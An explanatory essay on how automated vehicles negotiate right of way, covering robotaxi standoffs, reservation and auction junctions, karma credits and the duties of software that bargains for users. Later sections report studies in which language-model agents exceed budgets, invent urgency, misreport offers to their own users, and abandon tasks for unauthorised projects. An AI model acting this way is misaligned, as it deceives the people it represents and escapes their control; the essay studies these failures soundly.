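On 25 October 2026 bystanders in Austin filmed three robotaxis from different companies stuck on one street, according to 610 KONA's *Video Captures 3 Cybertaxis in Texas Behaving Like Human Drivers*. World Journal's *誰會讓路？3台無人計程車狹路相逢 德州奧斯汀真實上演* describes the video most fully. Cars were parked along both sides of the street, and a Tesla Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was stuck behind one. A Waymo going the same way took the middle of the road and met a Zoox coming towards it. The Zoox backed up a little at a time until a parked car blocked it. The Waymo kept moving closer, although there seemed to be space to pass.

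The video stops before anyone gets free, and reports of it differ. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a reposted item on a Chinese news site, the Cybercab was the vehicle that tried to reverse. The item blames the standoff on the companies' separate software, which doesn't let their vehicles share their intended moves or agree on priority. World Journal reports that some viewers guessed instead that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and was treating it as a car to follow. If they were right, a priority rule wouldn't have helped, because the Waymo's software hadn't detected a conflict.

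Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that engineers trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in different ways. *Tesla Robotaxi and Waymo come head-to-head in Texas, see how they react*, from Supercar Blondie, describes an earlier standoff between two vehicles, in which a Tesla and a Waymo met at a narrow opening in Austin and took five minutes to settle who would go first. The Tesla eventually gave way, and many viewers suspected that a remote operator had stepped in. In November 2026, a Waymo turned into the wrong lane in Austin and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

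Vehicles with the same owner can still end up in a standoff. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two Waymos that sat facing each other at a junction while traffic built up, until one turned right.

Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes footage Tesla released of its robotaxis stopping for a Waymo that had swung wide and for an Avride vehicle that pulled out too close. A handful of clips can't show how common standoffs are, and Tesla chose ones in which its own cars do well. But the opportunities for such encounters are growing quickly. Tesla had 42 automated vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, while Waymo added 771 in six months, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). If two companies both double their fleets on the same streets, their vehicles will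 meet about four times as often.

### Reserving a place in the junction

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, designed a junction where vehicles book their crossing in advance. *Legal and Ethical Implications of Applications based on Agreement Technologies* (Santos, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) describes their 2008 version, which has no traffic lights. A program called the intersection manager divides the junction into small squares and keeps a timetable for each.

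1. An approaching vehicle's agent sends its arrival time, speed, lane and intended turn.
2. The manager simulates the crossing and works out which squares the vehicle would occupy at each moment.
3. If nobody has booked any of those squares for those moments, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it refuses, and the agent tries again for a later time.
4. The vehicle adjusts its speed to arrive on schedule and crosses.

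Suppose one vehicle has booked the central square from 12.0 to 12.8 seconds from now, and another asks for it from 12.5 to 13.4. The manager rejects the second request, so that vehicle slows slightly and books 12.9 to 13.8 instead. This delays it by 0.4 seconds, whereas a red light might have delayed it by half a minute. In Dresner and Stone's simulations, delays were far shorter than with traffic lights when traffic was balanced and every vehicle was automated.

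First-come-first-served reservations give each slot at an intersection to whichever vehicle asks first, which can cause delays when one road is much busier than the other. A stream of cars on a main road may have to keep slowing down for single cars from a side street, while a traffic light would have let the whole stream through together. In *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks* (2016), Michael Levin, Stephen Boyles and Rahul Patel found road networks in which these reservations caused more delay than traffic lights did.

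First come, first served has a lot in its favour as a rule of fairness. People already accept it in shops, it needs no information about anyone's wealth or plans, and no agent can improve its user's place by exaggerating. But it treats someone on the way to hospital the same as someone out for a drive.

### Asking to move over

Lane changes happen where there is no junction manager, so vehicles have to settle priority between themselves. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency*, define right of way as the preferential right to occupy a certain area for a certain time. Each area has one owner at a time. Everyone else must keep out unless the owner agrees, and anyone who enters without permission is responsible for any resulting crash.

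Some of this space isn't open to negotiation. Zhao and colleagues call it the forbidden area, and behind a leading car its length is:

F = v_f ρ + v_f² / (2 a_f) − v_l² / (2 a_max)

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, ρ is the follower's reaction time, a_f is how hard the follower is assumed to brake, and a_max is the hardest possible braking. If the result is negative, F is zero. The formula gives the gap the follower needs to stop safely if the leader suddenly brakes as hard as it can. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, follower braking of 7.2 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², the forbidden area is about 13 metres long. If the follower brakes at only 4 m/s², it grows to 35 metres. A vehicle designed with the more cautious assumption will therefore find far fewer gaps it can move into.

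A car in the target lane has a forbidden area in front of it and a negotiable area beyond that. Entering the negotiable area would make the car's driver slow down but wouldn't endanger her. The merging vehicle first adjusts its position. If it can move over without entering either area, it merges. If it would enter only the negotiable area, it signals a request and merges if the other driver agrees. A human driver can ask with an indicator and agree by easing off the accelerator, so this doesn't strictly require radio contact.

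Zhao and colleagues compare this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the technology company Mobileye. As they describe it, a vehicle following those rules has to wait for a gap in which it won't affect anyone, and other vehicles must yield unconditionally once it starts to move over. They report that in simulation, negotiation noticeably increased the share of successful lane changes without compromising safety. Their main model assumes that everyone knows the same rules and is willing to cooperate, although they also examine what happens when negotiation fails.

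The same distinction applies to the narrow street in Austin. A shared protocol would have had to identify which vehicle could back up as well as which one arrived first, because the parked car behind the Zoox would have kept it from backing out of the way even if it had agreed to.

A driver who owns negotiable space has no selfish reason to give it up, because yielding delays her by a few seconds and she will probably never meet the other driver again. One solution is to pay her to yield.

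### Bidding for a slot

Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski turned the reservation system into an auction in 2012. Santos and colleagues, who include Ossowski, explain how it works. Each agent submits a sealed bid with its request. The manager collects bids for a short time, then looks for the best set of requests that don't conflict. Each bid covers all the squares and moments a vehicle needs, because reserving only part of a crossing would be useless. Winners pay the amount they bid, and losers can bid again in the next round.

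In simulations of a single junction, users who bid more waited less. Even the highest bids couldn't eliminate delay, because a rich user could still be stuck behind a poorer one who was losing auctions. Average delay was higher than under first come, first served, because the manager accepted the highest bids instead of letting through as many vehicles as possible. The difference grew as the junction got busier. Someone buying time at a crowded junction therefore gained less of it than other users lost in total.

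The result changed in a simulated network resembling Madrid's main roads. Each junction there had a minimum price, which rose or fell with demand:

new price = old price × (1 + (demand − capacity) / capacity)

If 30 vehicles want to use an approach that can handle 20, a price of 1 euro rises to 1.50 and, if demand stays the same, to 2.25 and then 3.38. Agents that could see these prices chose other routes, much as the toll spread drivers over two roads in the earlier example. Average travel times were lower than under first come, first served, and users who paid more still waited less. But the comparison favored the auction, because drivers in the first-come-first-served network picked the route that was fastest on empty roads, without prices to indicate congestion. Some of the benefit may have come from information about congestion, which a city could provide without an auction.

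A more basic problem with auctions is that they measure need in money. Suppose a rich user in no hurry bids 2 euros to save ten seconds, and a poor user with an emergency bids 1 euro. The rich user goes first. But if an extra euro matters ten times as much to the poor user, saving ten seconds is worth as much to her as 10 euros would be to him. By choosing the highest bid, the auction gives the time to the person who needs it less.

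The auction would be fairer if the rich user's 2 euros went to the person who waits. On an ordinary day, she might gladly wait ten seconds for 2 euros. But her bid of 1 euro was limited by what she could afford, so it doesn't show that she would accept 2 euros to be late in an emergency.

In *Auction-based Autonomous Intersection Management* (2013), Dustin Carlino, Stephen Boyles and Peter Stone proposed another remedy, in which a "benevolent" system agent also places bids to keep travel times reasonable for users with small budgets. They tested their auctions, which could work with stop signs and traffic signals as well as reservations, in simulation on city-sized maps. If the system agent added 1.50 euros to the poor user's bid, she would win with 2.50. But it would be just as likely to help her on the way to the cinema, since a small budget is not evidence of urgency.

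### Can a city sell priority on a public road?

Santos and colleagues tested Vasirani and Ossowski's auction mainly against Spanish law, under which roads are public property that everyone may use on equal terms. They concluded that the original design would violate freedom of movement because its minimum price meant nobody could cross without paying, even someone with no other route. They don't think charging is unlawful in itself, since EU law doesn't guarantee that people can travel free of charge and Spain's Supreme Court has accepted tolls that differ between users.

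Their main correction is to let a vehicle cross for free after it has waited a certain time. They also want a public authority to set a maximum price. They may not acknowledge how much both changes weaken the auction. If anyone can cross free after thirty seconds, a bid can save at most thirty seconds, so few people will offer much. If the maximum price is 1 euro, the rich user and the poor user in the example both bid 1 euro, and the manager needs another rule to choose between them, most likely first come, first served.

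The right to free passage is useful only if the wait is short enough. A ten-minute wait would preserve free passage but leave poor users much worse off than at a traffic light. Under Spanish law a private company could run the junction for profit, and it would earn more if the free option were slow. A public authority would therefore have to set the wait as well as the price.

Santos and colleagues suggest discounts for full vehicles, low-emission vehicles, disabled drivers, people on low incomes and people in areas with little public transport. One way to apply them is to multiply the bid. With a multiplier of 2.5, the poor user's 1 euro would count as 2.50 and she would go first. But giving her that multiplier requires data on her income, and Santos and colleagues consider the original auction neutral partly because it doesn't build profiles of its users. They also want managers to keep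 records of bids and crossings, usually for about five years, so that auditors can look for discrimination. Those records would also show where people went and how urgently they wanted to get there.

Emergency vehicles would be exempt from bidding and would cross first. That rule is easy to program, but other vehicles still have to be able to get out of the way. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, as Axios confirmed with the company and the emergency services in *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). According to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*, Waymo said the vehicle had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way. It couldn't do so quickly enough, and a police officer eventually got in and drove it off. The head of the ambulance service said that crews were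 on the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the delay had affected any patient.

### Credits that money can't buy

Santos and colleagues suggest limiting how many reservations a person can make each month or year. People would then save them for trips that mattered. Karma schemes develop this idea into a currency. Each user has credits that can't be bought, and when two vehicles meet, their agents each bid some of these credits. The higher bidder goes first and, in the simplest version, gives its bid to the one that waits.

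If the two users from the auction each get ten credits, the rich one, who is in no hurry, bids 1 and the poor one bids 6.

| | Rich user, no hurry | Poor user, emergency | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bids in euros | 2 | 1 | Rich user |
| Bids in credits | 1 | 6 | Poor user |
| Credits afterwards | 16 | 4 | |

The rich user's wealth no longer helps him. He could have bid all ten credits, but then he would have none left for his own next emergency. By waiting ten seconds when the delay hardly matters to him, he earns six credits to use on a more urgent trip.

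Suppose a ten-second wait causes a user 1 unit of inconvenience on an ordinary trip and 10 on an urgent one, and one trip in ten is urgent. If a coin toss decides which of two users waits, the average inconvenience per encounter is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 units. If the more urgent user always goes first, an urgent user waits only when both are urgent, which happens once in a hundred encounters. The average falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1.09 units, a reduction of 43 percent. The same number of people still wait, and in the long run everyone waits equally often.

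In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues calculated how self-interested users would bid if each chose the best strategy given what the others did. Total welfare came very close to what a central planner could achieve. Ezzat Elokda and colleagues extended the model in *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2023), where members of a large population meet at random. They proved that a stable pattern of bidding exists, and their numerical results were both efficient and fair as long as users cared enough about the future, because someone who doesn't think ahead spends everything at once and then has to wait when it matters.

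Those results came from calculation, and real people might bid badly. Elokda and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment, reported in *Karma* (2024), in which participants repeatedly competed for a resource they needed more at some times than others. The scheme increased their welfare even though they had no training. It worked best when urgent needs were rare but intense, and when participants chose between two bids. For a vehicle, this suggests a single "I'm in a hurry" button that spends a fixed number of credits. The participants weren't in traffic, so the experiment can't show whether people would remember to save credits over months of driving.

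### What could go wrong with karma?

Karma limits false claims of urgency because an agent that exaggerates has to spend more credits. A free "emergency" button would soon be worthless, because everyone would press it. But bidding credits only makes each person weigh their own trips against one another, not against other people's. A man whose most important appointment of the month is a tennis match can bid 6 credits for it, as much as a woman taking her child to hospital. Someone who needs dialysis three times a week has many more urgent trips than he does but gets no extra credits. A city could give dialysis patients an allowance, but they would have to prove their condition, and other people would have reason to fake one.

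Saved credits create a different kind of inequality. A user who gives way 200 times at 1 credit each can then bid 7 at 28 junctions in a row, beating an emergency bid of 6 every time. A maximum balance would prevent this, but a user who had reached it would gain nothing more by giving way. Credits could instead expire slowly, or the scheme could regularly take a share of large balances and divide it among everyone. Elokda and colleagues propose redistribution to remedy some of the problems that arise when users differ. Redistribution makes saving less worthwhile, so a city would have to find a rate that still let people save for a real emergency.

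New users need some credits to start with, because otherwise a visitor who has to get to hospital on her first day would go last at every junction. But if every new account comes with ten credits, a user can spend them, close the account and open another. Tying each account to a driving licence would stop most of this cheating, though many robotaxi passengers don't have a licence.

Fleets make it harder to keep people from buying priority with money. Suppose an operator's 1,000 empty vehicles each give way twenty times a day for 1 credit. The operator collects 20,000 credits a day, enough for about 2,850 bids of 7 credits each for passengers who pay a premium fare. It has then sold priority for euros, which the scheme was supposed to prevent. The credits should therefore belong to the passenger and follow her from one company's vehicles to another's, and an empty vehicle should earn none.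 That would require companies to share an accounting system, and whoever ran it would know a great deal about people's movements.

### People who have no agent

Every mechanism in this section except the game of chicken assumes that the parties can exchange messages or at least recognise each other's signals. A pedestrian at the kerb, a child on a bicycle and the driver of an old car have no reservations or credits.

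Old cars are the easiest to include. Santos and colleagues suggest that a junction alternate between periods for vehicles with the software and periods for those without it, with the length of each period depending on how many of those vehicles are waiting. Its designers would also have to decide whether a minute's wait matters equally to both groups. If the junction simply favoured the longer queue, owners of old cars would wait longer as their numbers fell.

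Pedestrians could be worse off than they are now. A reservation system fills gaps in traffic that a traffic light would have left empty, and people cross during those gaps. Under a karma system, an agent earns credits for giving way to another vehicle but none for giving way to a pedestrian. A fixed legal duty to stop at crossings would limit the harm, but an agent choosing between two equally lawful manoeuvres would still have a reason to prefer the one that earns credits.

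Pedestrians could use an app or carry a transmitter that bids for them. As with the electronic devices proposed for cyclists, people outside the vehicle would have to buy equipment, in this case so that vehicles can save time. This system would also leave out small children and anyone whose phone was dead.

A public agent could bid for them instead, as Carlino, Boyles and Stone's system agent does for users with small budgets. Sensors would detect someone waiting, and the agent would raise its bid by 1 credit every five seconds. After 35 seconds it would bid 7 and beat the emergency bid of 6. Ten people waiting together could raise the bid faster, just as a full bus could reasonably count for more than a car with one person in it. The city would have to either create credits for these bids, which would slowly make everyone else's worth less, or collect them from users as a tax.

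Keeping pedestrians out of the market would be simpler. The junction could stop all vehicles within about thirty seconds of someone reaching the kerb, whatever the agents had bid. A busy crossing might then stop traffic every half minute and lose much of the time that reservations save. But pedestrians would know how long they had to wait, and nobody in a vehicle could pay to make them wait longer.

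## What does software that negotiates for a user owe that user and everyone else?

An agent that bids credits at a junction, or requests to merge into a full lane, is bargaining with its user's time. To do this well, it needs information on how much a few seconds matter to her on that trip, but she probably won't want to be asked at every lane change.

### Learning what the user would trade

In their 2017 paper *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues identified three obstacles to software that bargains for people. Agents had too little information about what their users wanted, researchers had mostly studied single encounters, and people were reluctant to hand over control.

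An agent can learn more by asking, but people soon tire of questions. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, a longer version of the paper, suggests weighing the expected value of an answer against the bother to the user. Suppose, as in the earlier credit example, that a ten-second wait causes a passenger 1 unit of inconvenience on an ordinary trip and 10 on an urgent one, and that one trip in ten is urgent. Another vehicle offers credits worth 4 units to go first. Accepting leaves her 3 units better off on an ordinary trip and 6 worse off on an urgent one. An agent that never asks should accept, gaining her 2.1 units on average. An agent that asks would accept only on ordinary trips, gaining her 2.7 on average.

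The answer is therefore worth 0.6 units, or about six seconds of ordinary waiting, and reading the question might take her that long. But if the trip includes twenty such encounters, one answer at the start is worth as much as two minutes. So the agent should ask before the trip, and again only if something changes, such as a traffic jam that makes her late.

A user's answer may still mislead the agent. People struggle to state their preferences, and the wording of a question can reverse them. Someone might agree to arrive two minutes later but refuse to let twelve cars go ahead of her, even if the delay is the same. Baarslag and colleagues also cite research showing that people judge a deal partly by what the other side got, whether they lost face and whether anyone listened to them. A passenger might happily give up ten seconds at a roundabout but resent losing five to a driver who cuts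 in. Preferences also change over months, so an agent that never checks them again will eventually serve wishes its user no longer has.

In a single merge, drivers have little to bargain over, because one needs the space and can offer only money in return. Over many encounters, drivers can exchange favours, and credit schemes formalise this exchange. The researchers warn that people would still disagree about whether fairness means equal turns or priority for those in greater need.

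They recommend that the agent win trust by explaining the possible consequences in terms a user can understand. A vehicle could, for instance, display a guarantee that its considerate setting will add at most three minutes. They also think it can be useful for an agent to be unpredictable to its opponents. That may help an agent haggle over a price, but it is dangerous in a merge, where the other driver has to predict the vehicle's path to avoid hitting it.

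Language models have since made the questions much easier to ask, because agents can now discuss preferences in ordinary language. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic each spent less than ten minutes telling a model what they would buy and sell, and for how much. Agents then traded for them without checking back. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 for real goods, and the employees were broadly satisfied. They were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, so other people might be less satisfied. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which a single question would have prevented. The experiment didn't test whether agents can tell when to interrupt their users.

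Negotiating agents may also fail to use what they learn about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents kept track of it accurately but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than each side's preferences did.

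None of these language-model negotiators is a driving system. They bargain in text over many turns, while a merge takes a few seconds. Their behavior is evidence about delegated bargaining and applies to driving only by analogy.

### Loyalty

Agency law has long governed people who bargain for others, such as estate agents and brokers. An agent must put his principal's interests ahead of his own in the business he handles for her. He may not secretly profit from it, and he may represent two people with conflicting interests only if both know and agree.

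A robotaxi's software already serves both the passenger and the fleet operator. Suppose a robotaxi has priority at a merge, and another of the operator's vehicles signals to go first because it is late for a booking. Giving way helps the operator and delays the passenger by ten seconds. If she thinks the robotaxi is negotiating for her, the operator has used her time without asking. This is disloyal by the standard for human agents, however short the delay.

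An operator can avoid the problem by telling passengers in advance that its vehicles give way to one another whenever this saves time overall. A passenger then loses on some trips and gains on others, as with the route app whose users take turns on the slower road. The operator may also refuse to push as hard as she would like, because it can be loyal to her without being rude or reckless. But it shouldn't sell her place to another vehicle and keep the payment.

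Software can be disloyal to its user even when its operator doesn't intend it to be. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to an agent whose motives differ from her own. They think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a badly specified objective can still lead an agent to act against people's intentions. If a fleet's software is rewarded for completed rides per hour, it will delay a passenger by ten seconds whenever that speeds up the next pick-up.

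When two of the same operator's vehicles meet, the same program may know how long each passenger is willing to wait. Like a broker representing both sides, it could easily favour one over the other. A fixed rule, such as taking turns, would be safer than having the program bargain with itself.

### Staying within the mandate

An agent's mandate is the set of limits within which it may bargain for its user or commit them to a deal without asking again. For example, a passenger might let her vehicle spend up to three credits and accept up to three minutes of delay.

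Under agency law, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told him he may do and what he can reasonably infer from that. He has apparent authority to do what the principal has led other people to believe he may do. Suppose a buyer's agent agrees to pay more than the buyer allowed. If the buyer had given the seller good reason to think the agent could do this, she generally has to honour the deal and can claim her loss from the agent. Otherwise, the deal doesn't bind her unless she later approves it, and the agent may have to compensate the seller.

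Suppose the passenger's vehicle bids 6 credits instead of 3. The other vehicle has given up its place and couldn't have checked her limit, so by analogy the payment should stand, and whoever supplied the agent should refund her the extra 3. If her vehicle had exceeded her limit on delay instead, nobody could give her the time back. Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks with irreversible effects need stricter safeguards, and a merge is such a task.

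Language models don't always stay within the limits they are given. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including cars and electronics. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale price. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget about 12 percent of the time, and o3, the strongest negotiator overall, did so nearly 3 percent of the time. No model exceeded a budget at or above the retail price, where there was little reason to, so the violations affected buyers who had less to spend. These models are now old, and current ones may do better.

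An operator can reduce the risk by enforcing the limit outside the agent. For example, the system that holds the passenger's credits could reject any bid above 3. A limit on delay is harder to enforce, because the vehicle can't control how long other people make it wait.

Generous limits can also hurt the user. In the same experiments, buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts because their agents tended to accept any price within budget. The discounts at the largest and smallest budgets differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Similarly, an agent whose passenger tolerates a three-minute delay might accept the full delay and get nothing in return.

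### Honesty

Suppose the vehicle tells other drivers that its passenger is on her way to hospital when she is going to the cinema. Baarslag and colleagues ask whether agents should lie for their users. Their claim that human lawyers may, and to some extent should, lie for their clients is overstated. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to other people, though a comment on the rules allows some posturing about price and about what a client would settle for. By that standard, the agent could say that its passenger would rather not wait, even if she doesn't mind much, but it couldn't say that she is going to hospital.

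An ordinary request to merge is free, unlike a bid of credits, so false claims of urgency can make true ones useless. Suppose one trip in ten is urgent and agents also claim urgency on half of the others. Over 100 trips, agents make 10 true claims and 45 false ones, so a claim has only an 18 percent chance of being true. Other drivers will soon stop giving way, which most harms passengers with real emergencies, such as someone going to hospital.

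Lying may not even benefit the agent that lies. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) studies bargaining between language models when one side knows more than the other. The better-informed agents were systematically dishonest, but their dishonesty did not get them better deals. Training agents to bargain more profitably made them stronger negotiators but less honest. Training both sides together produced deals that favoured the seller and left the two sides worse off in total than before training.

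In the die-roll experiments described earlier, people asked machines to cheat for them. Here the dishonesty came from a training goal that didn't mention it. An operator that trained its vehicles only to save time might likewise end up with software that invents emergencies.

### Disclosure

An honest agent can still keep some information private. Zhu and colleagues told their buyers' agents not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but many revealed it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then moved its price towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. Similarly, if a vehicle announced that its passenger could wait thirty seconds, she would probably have to wait that long.

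Other road users need to know what the vehicle is about to do and whose interest any request for special treatment serves. An empty robotaxi rushing to its operator's next fare shouldn't claim that a passenger has an emergency, since people may be willing to wait for an emergency but not for a fare. A vehicle that is carrying a passenger doesn't have to reveal their name, destination or medical condition to ask for room.

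The passenger needs to know what the agent gave away. After a trip, the vehicle could report that it had let in seven vehicles, one of them from its own fleet, and that this had added 70 seconds to the trip. Few passengers would read this every day, but one who suspected the operator of using her time for its own benefit could check. Before the trip, the operator should tell her about any standing rule that might work against her.

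### Does involving the user help?

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether an agent behaves better when its user takes part in the negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent language models across seven bargaining games, such as selling a bicycle, dividing $100 or agreeing on a contract. In half of them, both agents received written instructions describing their users' preferences. In the other half, one agent instead had to ask its user about these preferences through a private channel, and the user, played by another language model, had to approve the final deal.

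Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. They made smaller concessions and more offers, 5.0 per negotiation compared with 2.9. But a language model that read the transcripts judged their conduct to be worse.

| Share of negotiations in which the agent... | No user present | User present |
|---|---|---|
| Presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit | 2.9% | 17.4% |
| Misbehaved towards the other side | 2.6% | 5.5% |
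| Misbehaved towards its own user | Not possible | 14.3% |

The agents' misbehaviour towards the other side included false statements about the offers, invented urgency and promises about things outside the negotiation. Invented urgency was rare but rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. The most common fault towards users was misreporting the negotiation, which happened in 13 percent of cases. One agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller wouldn't go lower, although the seller had never said so. In another negotiation, the user described a figure as a strong target rather than a minimum, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

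None of this misbehaviour was associated with better deals. The extra earnings seem to come from what users said, because the earnings disappeared when users answered every question with a neutral phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Agents still misbehaved towards these passive users in 8.6 percent of negotiations. Longer negotiations gave agents more chances to misbehave, but length explained only about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side.

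Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in half of its negotiations and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent, so an average across models is a poor guide to any particular agent. Agents with a user also had to find out preferences that the others received in writing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a user. Simulated users may be easier or harder to mislead than real ones.

The results are still a reason not to rely on the user's approval as a safeguard. If an agent misdescribes an offer, the user's consent to it means little. A vehicle that asks its passenger to approve a deal should show her the terms as the other vehicle sent them, not the negotiating software's summary. It could do this before a long trip or for a standing arrangement, but not during a merge, when nobody could read the terms.

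### Stronger and weaker agents

A loyal, honest agent can still be bad at bargaining. Zhu and colleagues compared deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with weaker agents paid up to about 2 percent more, while sellers with weaker agents received 9.5 percent less on average, and 14 percent less if they used GPT-3.5.

Anthropic found a similar gap with real people and goods. Some participants were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals at 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Telling an agent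 to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so tougher instructions probably wouldn't have closed the gap for people with Haiku.

If vehicles haggled freely over who goes first, passengers with cheaper software would probably wait longer without realising it. Someone who lost two seconds at every merge couldn't tell whether the cause was bad luck or a bad agent. Better negotiating software is no reason to go first, whereas a price at least reflects, however imperfectly, how much each side wants to. Simple protocols leave less room for skill. If a vehicle can only use a fixed number of credits to signal that its passenger is in a hurry, a more persuasive agent has no advantage.

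### Whose preferences should count?

One answer is that the software should follow its user's preferences within rules that protect everyone else. People expect much the same of a taxi driver or a lawyer, and this approach lets a passenger decide how to spend her own time. But many lawful bargains can add up to an unfair result. If every automated vehicle takes every gap it can negotiate, a human driver on a slip road may never be able to merge, even though nobody has broken a rule.

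*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a relationship between an assistant, its user, its developer and society, and calls the assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense. This covers the driver on the slip road and a case the first answer leaves out, the operator that sells a passenger's place. But somebody has to decide what counts as disproportionate, and a developer that balanced these interests inside its own software would be judging a conflict it was part of.

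A public authority could decide who goes first instead. German law already requires drivers to alternate where a lane ends, so every driver knows whose turn it is without negotiating. Such a rule treats people equally whatever software they have, but it can't account for a passenger's urgent appointment.

Each of these answers works best for a different part of the problem. The authority should decide what isn't open to negotiation, including safe distances, pedestrians' priority and how long anyone can be kept waiting. Within those limits, the user's preferences should decide how she spends her own time and credits. The developer's and operator's commercial interests should count only through terms she has seen. This protects the driver on the slip road less than a full balance would, so the authority would have to watch the overall pattern of traffic and change the rules if some people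 regularly lost out.

### When should the agent hand a decision over?

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes deciding in advance which conflicts a vehicle may settle by itself. An ordinary operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system can drive safely, such as certain roads and weather. The paper's value-aligned version also ranks the goals that the vehicle may trade against each other, and specifies when it may start making these trade-offs, when it has to stop, and who decides after that.

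In their example, a vehicle on a motorway may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic. Its driver has said she will accept a journey up to 20 percent longer. If the vehicle is 85 percent confident that it will exceed that limit, it asks her what to do. If it is 70 percent confident that it has to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The design includes a fallback manoeuvre in case nobody responds in time.

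This suits merging well. On a 30-minute journey, the vehicle could let other people in freely until the total delay was about to exceed six minutes, so the driver would face one question about the total instead of dozens about individual gaps. The researchers haven't tested this design on the road, and they leave open how often a vehicle may neglect one of its goals and still count as respecting that goal.

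A harder problem is who should decide when interests conflict. The driver can reasonably choose between her own time and her own fuel. But if her time conflicts with a cyclist's comfort, letting her decide leaves the choice to an interested party. A robotaxi might refer the decision to a remote operator who works for the fleet, which is no better when the passenger's interest conflicts with the fleet's. A public rule should settle conflicts with outsiders such as the cyclist, and if the rule is unclear, the vehicle should take the more cautious option.

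In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues that developers should train agents to leave authority over agreements and priorities with their users. An agent could do extensive work within an approved mandate but would have to refer any commitment beyond it to the user. He applies this to robots and other devices in public spaces too, because requests passed between devices could gradually redirect them towards purposes nobody had authorised. He cites a July 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents working on separate tasks found notes from other agents in shared files and abandoned their own tasks to join unauthorised projects.

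On this view, a vehicle may let another car in without asking its user. But it should ask before promising to give way to a delivery fleet every morning in return for priority every evening, because that would commit her on journeys she hasn't yet planned. Sunehag is also wary of a device taking directions from people it hasn't been assigned to follow. On the road, this needs an exception for duties the vehicle already owes, such as obeying a police officer or stopping for a pedestrian, whether or not its user would agree.

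### Who answers for a bad bargain?

A human agent who injures someone is liable, even if he was following instructions. If he is an employee and did it in the course of his work, his employer is usually liable as well. The victim can therefore claim against either, and the agent has a personal reason to refuse a dangerous order. If two drivers agree that one will squeeze past a cyclist, their agreement is no defence against her claim.

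The comparison with a human agent fails for software. US agency law traditionally treats a computer program as a tool of the people who use it, so the program has no legal duties of its own. It also has no money to pay compensation and no licence to lose. An employer can choose and supervise a broker, but a passenger can do neither with a robotaxi's software. One overnight update can also change how every vehicle in the fleet bargains.

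Software can make deals that bind people. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of it. A paid reservation at a junction might qualify, though an unpaid favour in a merge probably wouldn't. A company also can't easily disown what its software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a vehicle that signalled it would wait and then drove off.

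Baarslag and colleagues think users should be responsible for an agent's objectives and the principles it follows. That makes sense for someone who writes her own instructions, but a robotaxi passenger who presses "I'm in a hurry" chooses only a goal. The company chooses nearly everything else, including what the vehicle may say and do to achieve that goal.

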